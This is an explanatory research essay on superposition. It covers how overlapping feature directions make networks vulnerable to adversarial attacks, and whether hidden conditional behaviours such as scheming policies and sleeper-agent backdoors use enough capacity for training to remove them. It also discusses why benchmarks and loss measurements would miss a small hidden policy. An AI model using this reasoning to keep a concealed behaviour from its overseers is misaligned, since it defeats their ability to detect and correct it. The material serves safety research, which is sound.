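In the running example of a million features in 4,096 dimensions, two directions typically overlap by about 1/64, with either sign. Suppose one feature is inactive, its reading starts at zero, and the network ignores readings below 0.5. Raising another feature by 1 moves this reading by only 1/64, so reaching the threshold takes a total change of 32 across other features. About half a million of them have a positive overlap with the inactive feature, and an attacker can concentrate the change on a few of these or spread it thinly over all of them:

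| Features raised | Change in each | Length of the whole change | Relative to an ordinary input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1 | 5.7 | 80% |
| 3,200 | 0.01 | 0.57 | 8% |
| 500,000 | 0.000064 | 0.045 | 0.6% |

The length of a change here is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For comparison, an ordinary input with 50 features at value 1 has a length of 7.1. In the last row, each feature adds one millionth to the reading, and half a million of them add 0.5. A random change of the same length would typically move the reading by 0.0007, about 700 times less, because its positive and negative contributions would mostly cancel.

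If values can fall as well as rise, the most effective attack changes each feature in proportion to its overlap with the target. If the feature directions have length 1, a change of length ε moves the target's reading by ε/√C, where C is the target's capacity, the fraction of a dimension devoted to it. A feature with a dedicated dimension has C = 1, so only a change in its own value moves its reading. In the example, C is about 0.4%, so this attack moves the reading about 16 times as far as an equal change to the target's value alone.

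The change is small only when measured in feature values. Raising a reading by 0.5 requires moving the activation vector by at least 0.5, or about 7% of its usual length, and matching the reading of a genuinely active feature requires moving it at least twice as far. A real attacker also has to alter pixels or words rather than set feature values directly, and the thresholds of earlier layers may filter out the smallest changes. But an attacker may also be able to exploit several layers in turn. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that false activations in one layer can add up to larger ones in the next.

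### Attacks on networks in superposition

Elhage and colleagues tested their ReLU network by altering its inputs by up to 10% of the average input's length. They first searched for harmful changes by following the gradient of the loss. This worked badly for very sparse inputs, because the ReLUs output zero about 99% of the time and small changes then have no effect. They therefore calculated the best attack on each feature from the weights and used the most harmful one. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. This fits the formula above, in which a reading's squared error is proportional to 1/C.

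More training data wouldn't necessarily protect a network from adversarial attacks. Elhage and colleagues point out that even with unlimited data, the best network for sparse inputs may use superposition, which leaves it vulnerable to them.

Gorton and Lewis repeated the experiment with a different attack on networks with 100 features in 20 dimensions. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a clear dip where the features formed opposed pairs. They don't explain the dip, but it may occur because a feature in an opposed pair overlaps with only one other, so an attacker has little interference to add up.

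In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) designed a task that shows whether an attack has fooled the network. Each input contains evidence for several classes, and the network has to compress the input into a narrow layer and then name the class with the most evidence. An attack succeeds only if the network's answer changes while the correct answer, recalculated from the altered input, stays the same.

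The theory predicts that the best attack for shifting the network's output from class A toward class B changes each piece of evidence according to how much its direction overlaps with the difference between the B and A directions. Stevinson and colleagues compared this prediction with attacks found by a gradient-based search, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The average similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30.

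This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The network is linear, and the predicted direction is the gradient of the difference between two class scores, so a search that follows gradients should find it. A search that used no gradients reached a similarity of only 0.55 in the network with 90 classes.

Removing superposition is a better test. When the width equalled the number of classes, the network gave each class its own dimension, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. In a further experiment, Stevinson and colleagues varied the number of classes separately from the width and measured accuracy under attack:

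| Width of the layer | One class per dimension | Two per dimension | Three per dimension | Four per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 99% | 76% | 31% | 11% |
| Five dimensions | 92% | 87% | 59% | 34% |

(These figures include the network's ordinary mistakes, so they can be below 100% even without superposition.)

The arrangement of the directions matters as well as their number. When the inputs were uncorrelated, different training runs gave different arrangements, and attacks designed for one network worked on another only 5% of the time. Strong correlations in the inputs led to nearly identical arrangements, and the success rate rose to 98%.

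However, superposition can't explain all adversarial examples. Stevinson and colleagues also inserted a narrow layer just before the output of image classifiers with ten classes. Widening this layer from two dimensions to ten, enough for each class to have its own, raised ordinary accuracy from 58% to 89%, but accuracy under attack only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Features in earlier layers may still have overlapped, or the attacks may have exploited something else. The researchers conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

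### Does robust training reduce superposition?

Adversarial training adds attacked inputs to the training data, so a network must keep its errors low even when interference is close to its worst. If overlapping directions make networks vulnerable, adversarial training should reduce superposition. Studies disagree about whether it does, but they measure different things.

In toy networks, researchers can inspect the feature directions. Elhage and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced superposition, but only eliminated it when the attacks were 80% as large as the input. Gorton and Lewis measured features per dimension by dividing the sum of the squared lengths of all feature directions by the width. Adversarial training lowered this number, and ordinary networks had about twice the average interference of robust ones.

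Gorton and Lewis had no list of features for ResNet-18, a real image classifier, so they used the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders instead. With the number of active latents fixed, the error was lower for models trained against stronger attacks. They interpret this as less superposition and say they can't think of another explanation. But the error could also fall if a robust model's activations varied along fewer directions, even if its features overlapped just as much.

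Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, also used sparse autoencoders, but measured how evenly activity is spread over the latents. They calculated each latent's share of total activation, took the entropy of these shares, and raised e to that power. Four latents with equal shares count as four effective features. If one latent has 97% of the activation and three others have 1% each, the four count as about 1.2.

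Adversarial training raised the effective number of features in some networks and lowered it in others. The number as much as doubled on tasks with two classes and fell by up to 60% on tasks with ten. Very narrow networks lost effective features on every task, while wide ones gained them even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on small photographs, early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the number in late layers grew up to fourfold. Bereska and colleagues suggest that networks with spare capacity add features that help defend against attacks, while networks without it have to drop some.

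Bereska and colleagues interpret the effective number as the number of neurons needed to avoid interference. But under the definition of interference used here, the four latents in the example would need four orthogonal directions however unequal their shares were. The measure also gives little weight to rare features. In one layer of the language model Pythia-70M, 21,000 latents were active at some point but counted as only 5,600 effective features. A rise or fall in this number is therefore weak evidence of whether a network has kept or dropped its rarest features.

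In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (August 2026), Elimadi studies adversarial training in toy networks by counting the features whose directions are at least 0.01 long. Adversarial training left fewer of these features at each of the four sparsity levels tested. In a second experiment, 30 of the 100 features had large values and 70 had small ones. The adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 features with small values at every sparsity level, even where ordinary training kept all 100.

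Elimadi concludes that robust networks have less superposition because they stop representing features that attacks can easily disrupt. But the experiment's design made this outcome very likely. The attacks had a length of roughly 1, while the weak features never exceeded 0.2, so an attack could completely overwrite any weak feature, and the network had little to gain from representing it.

These findings don't directly contradict one another. A robust network could drop its most fragile features and spread its activity more evenly over the rest. The first change would lower the count in toy models, and the second would raise the effective number. No study has applied all these measures to the same network, so it isn't clear how often this happens.

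It also isn't clear what adversarial training does to rare features, but it should tend to remove them. In ordinary training, a rare feature does little harm because it seldom fires. In adversarial training, an attack can trigger it falsely on any training input, so rarity still reduces the benefit of representing the feature but no longer reduces the harm. The toy experiments can't confirm that adversarial training removes rare features, because all the features within each network fired equally often.

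### Errors that training barely counts

The same calculation applies to a rarely active set of features in an ordinary network. The set of 50 features considered earlier fires on one input in a million. It adds nearly ten times the usual squared error on those inputs but almost nothing to the average loss. Even if the set caused an error of 1,000 every time it fired, the average loss would rise by only 0.001, or 0.02%. Training therefore puts little pressure on the network to reduce the set's interference with other features.

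False activation, in which the set fires when it should be silent, can by contrast cause many errors on ordinary inputs, because the set should be silent on almost all of them. Rare features therefore need higher thresholds, such as the 0.67 calculated earlier for a feature that fires on one input in a million. If crosstalk is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.128, as in that calculation, it crosses this threshold on fewer than one input in ten million, less than a tenth as often as the feature itself fires.

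The higher threshold gives much less protection on inputs unlike those in training. With the same crosstalk, raising it from 0.50 to 0.67 makes accidental crossings more than 500 times rarer, but an attacker needs a change only a third larger. Training also doesn't penalise false activations on inputs it never includes. Most unusual inputs aren't designed to do harm, so their effects should usually fall between those of random crosstalk and a deliberate attack.

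How easily a whole set of features can misfire depends on what activates it. If one feature activates all the others, moving the activation vector by 0.67 in the right direction can trigger the set. If all 50 features have to cross their thresholds separately and their directions are orthogonal, the vector has to move by 0.67 × √50, or 4.7, which is more than half its usual length. The second kind of set is therefore much harder to trigger by mistake, but training loss might be almost the same for both because accidental activations are so rare.

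Some evidence points to widespread false activation in a real network. Gorton and Lewis counted active autoencoder latents in ResNet-18 on 100,000 ordinary images and on attacked ones. In the last stage, the average rose from 126 on ordinary images to 351 under an attack that refined its changes over many steps. A simpler one-step attack raised it only to 128. We would expect this if strong attacks work by triggering many features at once. But researchers usually train autoencoders on ordinary inputs, so some of the extra latents may reflect a poor fit to unusual activations. The count also doesn't show whether any of these latents were normally rare.

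None of these attack experiments used a language model or tested a rarely active set of features. Language models take discrete tokens as input, so an attacker can't make arbitrarily small changes to their text as they can to an image. The calculations show that a set can add very little to the training loss and still share directions with the rest of the network. To find out how well the set is isolated, researchers would need to measure directly how much other readings change when it is active and how often unusual inputs activate it by mistake.

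## What does adding a rarely used behaviour do to a trained model?

Adding a rarely used behaviour probably takes up very little of a large model's capacity if it is easy to recognise when the behaviour applies and the model already has most of the features the behaviour needs. This matters in AI safety because the behaviour might be harmful. In *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith (2023) examines whether advanced AI systems might perform well in training in order to gain power later, which he calls scheming. He puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that is slightly above human level, understands its own training and was trained with standard methods. If such a model needed a second, hidden policy that used up capacity, training for low loss would tend to remove that policy.

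### The capacity argument

One version of this argument appears in *Training trace priors*, a post on the Alignment Forum, and in the comments on it. It has four premises:

1. A hidden policy needs machinery of its own, which ordinary behaviour doesn't use.
2. This machinery does nothing to lower the training loss.
3. It takes up capacity that could lower the loss if the model used it for something else.
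4. Training is sensitive enough to find that improvement.

The post defends the first two. A model that behaves well in training and badly later needs machinery that determines when and how it will switch. This machinery must stay inactive during training, or the loss would rise and training would select a different model.

A commenter suggests that weight decay might be enough to remove a rarely used behaviour. Weight decay shrinks every weight a little at each step, and only the gradient of the loss can restore them. This version of the argument doesn't need the third premise, since idle weights shrink even if nothing else needs their space.

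How fast idle weights shrink depends on the training settings. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, an idle weight loses 0.003% of its size per step. It halves in about 23,000 steps and falls to 5% of its original size after 100,000. But in a fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps with the same weight decay and a learning rate of 0.00001, it loses only 0.1%. Weight decay could therefore remove idle weights over a long training run, but it would hardly affect a behaviour that appears near the end.

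*Training trace priors* proposes an extra penalty for circuits in which some logic gate gives the same output on almost every training input, rather than assuming that ordinary training would discourage such circuits. It predicts that the penalty would push only slightly against deception, because a circuit could evaluate the decision to switch to deceptive behaviour in a different place for each input, so that every gate's output would vary somewhat.

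The first premise is also open to doubt. Another commenter describes a model that has only learned to add single digits, with the smaller number first. If it correctly adds 10 and 2, the behaviour is new, but the model may be using the same algorithm as in training. A harmful behaviour could likewise come from the model applying its usual algorithms to unusual inputs, in which case there would be no unused part for training to remove.

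An older post, *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?*, argues that most models that optimise for the training objective would be deceptive, so anyone who expects a different result has to name a property of stochastic gradient descent (SGD, the standard training method) that prevents deception. Competition for capacity would be one candidate, but only if it is strong enough to affect the result.

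### How much training could save

Carlsmith makes a related argument about computation rather than storage. He thinks scheming requires extra reasoning, which leaves fewer steps for the task itself. His example is a network with 1,000 layers that can perform up to 10,000 steps one after another. If the model must spend ten steps working out that good performance serves a later goal before it can start the task, that reasoning uses about 0.1% of the available steps.

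Carlsmith compares the extra reasoning that scheming requires with a possible advantage of scheming. Almost any long-term goal gives a schemer a reason to perform well, so training could settle on one that is simple to represent. He estimates that this saves at most a millionth of the parameters in a trillion-parameter model. He concludes that the extra reasoning probably matters more than the simpler goal, though he calls the calculation hazy. It might not apply to models that can reason in parallel with the task or remember an earlier conclusion.

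The two percentages measure different resources, but their effects on the loss can be roughly compared. Ten steps out of 10,000 amount to one layer out of 1,000, so losing them is a little like making the model 0.1% smaller. If the reducible part of the loss falls with the 0.36th power of the number of parameters, as in the open models discussed earlier, that part would rise by about 0.04%. Saving 0.0001% of the parameters would change it by about a thousandth as much.

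Carlsmith doubts that training is sensitive to either difference. He calls this insensitivity "slack" and says both effects could easily be "in the noise" compared with choices such as when to stop training. This directly challenges the fourth premise but doesn't refute it, because a small but consistent gradient can add up over a long training run even if no test of the finished model would detect its effect.

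*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming*, a reply to Carlsmith, goes further and guesses that this overhead doesn't matter for models like DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned by reinforcement learning to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. The author gives a 75% chance that if such a model began its reasoning with a short passage of scheming, a similar amount of training would fail to remove the passage, even with a mild penalty on length. This is a prediction of what an experiment would show.

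The author is nevertheless less worried than before, and now puts the risk at about 15%, down from about 25%, for the first systems that could speed up alignment research tenfold. The reasons have little to do with capacity. Models learn most of what they know from human text, in which people solving a maths problem are rarely plotting something else. The same weights also produce short answers and long reasoning, so good behaviour in one may carry over to the other.

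### The parts of a conditional behaviour

Whether a hidden behaviour takes up much capacity depends on which part of it we consider. A harmless example is a customer-service model that follows a special procedure when a message concerns a recalled product, which happens once in a million messages.

| Part of the behaviour | When it runs | What it takes up | Does rarity help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a recall | On every message | Computation, and features for the clues | No |
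| Features specific to the procedure | Only on recalls | Room in the activation vector | Yes, roughly in proportion to the firing rate |
| Computation that uses these features | Only on recalls, but its weights are always present | Parameters, and some noise from idle weights | Partly |
| Details of the procedure | Only on recalls | Bits stored in the weights | No |

The theory of marginal cost covers only the second row. Detection has to run on every message, including the 999,999 in a million that have nothing to do with a recall. *Training trace priors and speed priors* describes the simplest form of a decision to defect as a gate that outputs "false" throughout training and "true" afterwards. The circuit that computes this output has to process every input, even though the output never changes during training.

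The clues used for detection are also much more common than recalls. Suppose there are five clues, such as "mentions a safety notice", each active on 1% of messages. In the layer with a million features and 4,096 dimensions, the interference formulas give these five features an expected squared error of about 0.006 per input. Fifty features for the procedure add only about 0.00005, less than a hundredth as much. But the model probably needs features like the five clues for other purposes anyway, and if so, detection only has to combine them.

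A policy that reasons about its situation on every input is even less like a set of rarely active features. Suppose this reasoning uses only ten features, active on every input with varying values. Even if each feature's bias cancels the constant part of the crosstalk, the ten features raise its variance by about 5%. This adds about 0.2 to the total error of the existing features, roughly 4,000 times as much as the fifty rare features add.

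Carlsmith divides a schemer's extra reasoning into three tasks. A model could work out once that good performance serves its goal and then store the conclusion, which would take up some parameters. It has to check repeatedly whether it's time to act. Sabotage before then is optional, but carrying it out and concealing it takes further effort.

Checking for a real opportunity is easy only if real opportunities are obvious. Carlsmith compares making this check when developers keep setting traps to deciding whether to steal in a surveillance state where the police constantly try to trick people into stealing. Harder detection takes more computation on ordinary inputs, which strengthens the capacity argument, so the argument is weakest against a behaviour with a simple trigger.

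Extra reasoning doesn't always lower performance. According to a comment on the reply to Carlsmith, one OpenAI model reasoned at length about what would earn reward and became much more aware of its situation during training. The post's author replies that the quoted examples came from environments designed to encourage rule-breaking. If such reasoning raises the reward, training will strengthen it no matter how much computation it uses.

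The amount of stored information, in the last row of the table, doesn't depend on how often the behaviour comes up, but it can be small. The same author estimates that making a model try hard and use what it already knows takes at most a few kilobytes. At 2 bits per parameter, four kilobytes would fill about 16,000 parameters, or 0.0002% of a model with 8 billion. A behaviour that needs a large body of new facts would take far more.

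### Several models in one set of weights

An experiment from before the current theory of superposition shows how much unrelated computation can share the same weights. Cheung, Terekhov and colleagues (2019), in *Superposition of many models into one*, stored networks for up to 50 tasks in a single network. Their simplest method gives each task a random list of signs, one for each input to a layer:

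1. Multiply each column of a task's weight matrix by that task's sign for the corresponding input.
2. Add up the resulting matrices of all the tasks.
3. To use one task, multiply the layer's inputs by that task's signs.

The chosen task's signs cancel, because multiplying by −1 twice changes nothing. Every other task's weights still have random signs, so their contributions mostly cancel, leaving some noise. With T tasks and m inputs to the layer, the variance of this noise relative to the signal is about (T − 1)/m. For 50 tasks, the typical error is 15% of the signal at a width of 2,048 and 62% at a width of 128.

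In practice, Cheung and colleagues trained one network on the tasks in sequence, switching the signs each time, rather than training the tasks separately and adding the results. Each task used images of handwritten digits with the pixels shuffled in a different order. After 50 tasks, average accuracy on the last ten was 97.6%, compared with 61.8% for an ordinary network trained on the same sequence. At a width of 2,048, accuracy on the first task had hardly changed after training on the other 49, but it fell more in narrower networks.

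The comparison exaggerates how much capacity the method adds. The ordinary network did badly because training on each new task overwrote what it had learned from earlier ones, not necessarily because it lacked the capacity for all 50. Cheung and colleagues would expect a network trained on a mix of the tasks to do well. Recognising digits also needs only a small part of a wide network. However, the method worked on a larger image classifier, ResNet-18, which lost little accuracy on its first ten classes after learning four further sets of ten.

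With this kind of storage, each new task adds about 1/m to the noise variance of every other task, even if the network never uses the new one. At a width m of 2,048, that is 0.05%. The theory of packed circuits leads to a similar conclusion for circuits that are never active.

The experiment also doesn't test detection, because the researchers told the network which task it was doing. Performance was worse in a version that had only rough information about the task and used random complex numbers instead of signs, switching to different numbers at every training step and reusing them in the next cycle. *LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models* (2026) notes that later methods for storing several models still need a context, a mask or some other way to select among them. It tries to remove that need by adding together small weight updates trained for different language models, in the hope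 that each model will respond mainly to its own. Cheung's results therefore suggest that a wide network has plenty of room for a second policy, but not that it could recognise when to use it.

### Reusing existing features

A new behaviour may need few new features. Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated areas, which is called emergent misalignment. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) traces this to features for "misaligned personas", especially one for a toxic character. Fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless data, even on an unrelated subject, could reverse the change.

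Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, used sparse autoencoders to compare four open-weight models before and after such fine-tuning. Features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation became stronger, while features related to safety and the assistant's identity became weaker. Strengthening single features made previously well-behaved models give misaligned answers in up to 62% of cases, and adjusting them in misaligned models brought the rate back to nearly normal. Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for the likely origin of these features and found many stories about villains and domination.

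*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports the view that fine-tuning uses features the model already had. It identifies the relevant directions before any misaligned model exists and compares them with random directions. This addresses the possibility that fine-tuning creates the features and researchers only notice them afterwards.

A new behaviour requires far fewer new parameters if it reuses features the model already has. In a layer of width 4,096, reading out fifty new features takes about 205,000 weights and biases. Connecting a trigger to an existing persona feature takes one direction to detect the trigger and one to activate the feature, or 8,192 numbers, which is 25 times fewer. The persona feature may in turn activate many others that already work together.

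This is also a problem for the capacity argument's first premise. A model needs a representation of villains to predict the next word of a novel, so ordinary text keeps the feature in use and weight decay doesn't remove it. Only the connection to the new trigger is idle. Carlsmith similarly expects both schemers and other models to represent concepts such as honesty and human values in detail, and to differ mainly in how they use them.

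But reuse can have wide side effects even when it needs little capacity. Researchers noticed emergent misalignment because training on one narrow task changed behaviour in many others. A behaviour that has to stay confined to rare inputs needs a connection that is precise as well as small. The training may also damage other personas. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) leaves open whether a model's usual character can shift towards a harmful one without the model becoming worse at distinguishing its other characters. It proposes testing this by fine-tuning a model on harmful data while training it to keep its other characters' questionnaire answers the same.

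### What "no measurable difference" means

The most direct way to measure how much capacity a behaviour uses is to implant it in one copy of a model and compare that copy's ordinary performance with that of a copy without it. Researchers have implanted many such behaviours, usually called backdoors, which appear only when the model encounters a trigger. But a backdoor is considered successful partly because the model still performs similarly on ordinary inputs. *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, makes this similarity one of the requirements of the analogy. Successful backdoors therefore show that a hidden behaviour can have small side effects, but not that every hidden behaviour does.

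Standard benchmarks are also too noisy to detect changes this small. Suppose a model answers 70% of 14,000 questions correctly, about the number in MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. The standard error of its score is 0.39 percentage points. Comparing two models on the same questions is more precise, because most of their answers will agree. If 4% of the questions change from right to wrong or from wrong to right, the standard error of the difference is 0.17 points. A true difference of less than about a third of a point could easily go unnoticed.

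A third of a point on a benchmark can represent a lot of capacity. If a model with ten times as many parameters scores 15 points higher, a third of a point corresponds to about 5% of the parameters. In a model with 8 billion parameters, that is 400 million, about 25,000 times the 16,000 needed to store a few kilobytes of instructions. So "no measurable difference" on such a benchmark rules out a behaviour that takes up a large part of the model, but doesn't show whether the behaviour takes up 1% of the model or almost none of it.

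Measuring the loss on ordinary text is more sensitive, but still not enough to detect the smallest behaviours. Suppose that the 8-billion-parameter model has a reducible loss of 0.5 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and that the two copies' losses differ by 0.1 nats on a typical token. With the same exponent of 0.36, losing 16,000 parameters would raise the average loss by about 0.0000004 nats. Detecting this would take around 300 billion tokens, even if the tokens were independent.

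Even without sampling noise, any fine-tuning would change a model's performance slightly, as would the random order of the training data. A fair comparison therefore needs a control copy trained for just as long on similar data without the hidden behaviour, and both training runs should be repeated several times. Otherwise a drop in score may come from fine-tuning in general rather than the hidden behaviour, and an equal score may conceal a small loss that some other change has offset.

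### Behaviours that researchers train for directly

Some experiments test whether later training removes an implanted behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) gave language models harmful behaviours that appeared only under a specific condition and then applied standard safety training. In the discussion of the paper, Hubinger says that this training was highly effective on small models, but larger models were more likely to keep the behaviour.

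The effect of size fits the capacity argument, because a larger model has more spare capacity. But larger models may also learn to limit a behaviour more precisely to its trigger, so that training without the trigger doesn't change it. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

The behaviour also lasted longer in models trained to reason about deceiving their trainers, which seems to contradict the idea that extra reasoning makes a policy easier to remove. One co-author cautions that these models were compared only with models that did no such reasoning, so meaningless text before each answer might have had the same effect. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated about a 50% chance that the result would hold across many settings, and Hubinger called that estimate reasonable.

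Critics reply that researchers trained for these behaviours directly, so their survival doesn't show that ordinary training would produce them. For example, researchers can deliberately train a network that fits its training data and fails on everything else, but ordinary training rarely produces one. In the discussion, Dan Hendrycks, who has long worked on backdoors, thought the experiment showed that a backdoor can persist once it is there, but not how likely one is to arise without an attacker.

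The researcher Nora Belrose objected that the implanted behaviours depended on a simple cue in a fixed place. She argued that a scheming model would have to judge from subtle hints whether it could succeed, which would require much larger changes throughout its processing. She expected fine-tuning to alter those changes significantly. Hubinger agreed that the models weren't full examples of scheming, but he pointed to evidence that they consistently pursued the implanted goal in situations unlike those in training. He also noted that correction was harder in larger models and models with more reasoning, which he considered closer to actual scheming models.

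They disagree partly about how much of the model a realistic hidden policy would use. Detecting a fixed cue takes little processing, so *Sleeper Agents* tested the case where the capacity argument is weakest. If Belrose is right about how much processing a scheming model would need, much of that processing would also run on ordinary inputs, so ordinary training would affect far more of it.
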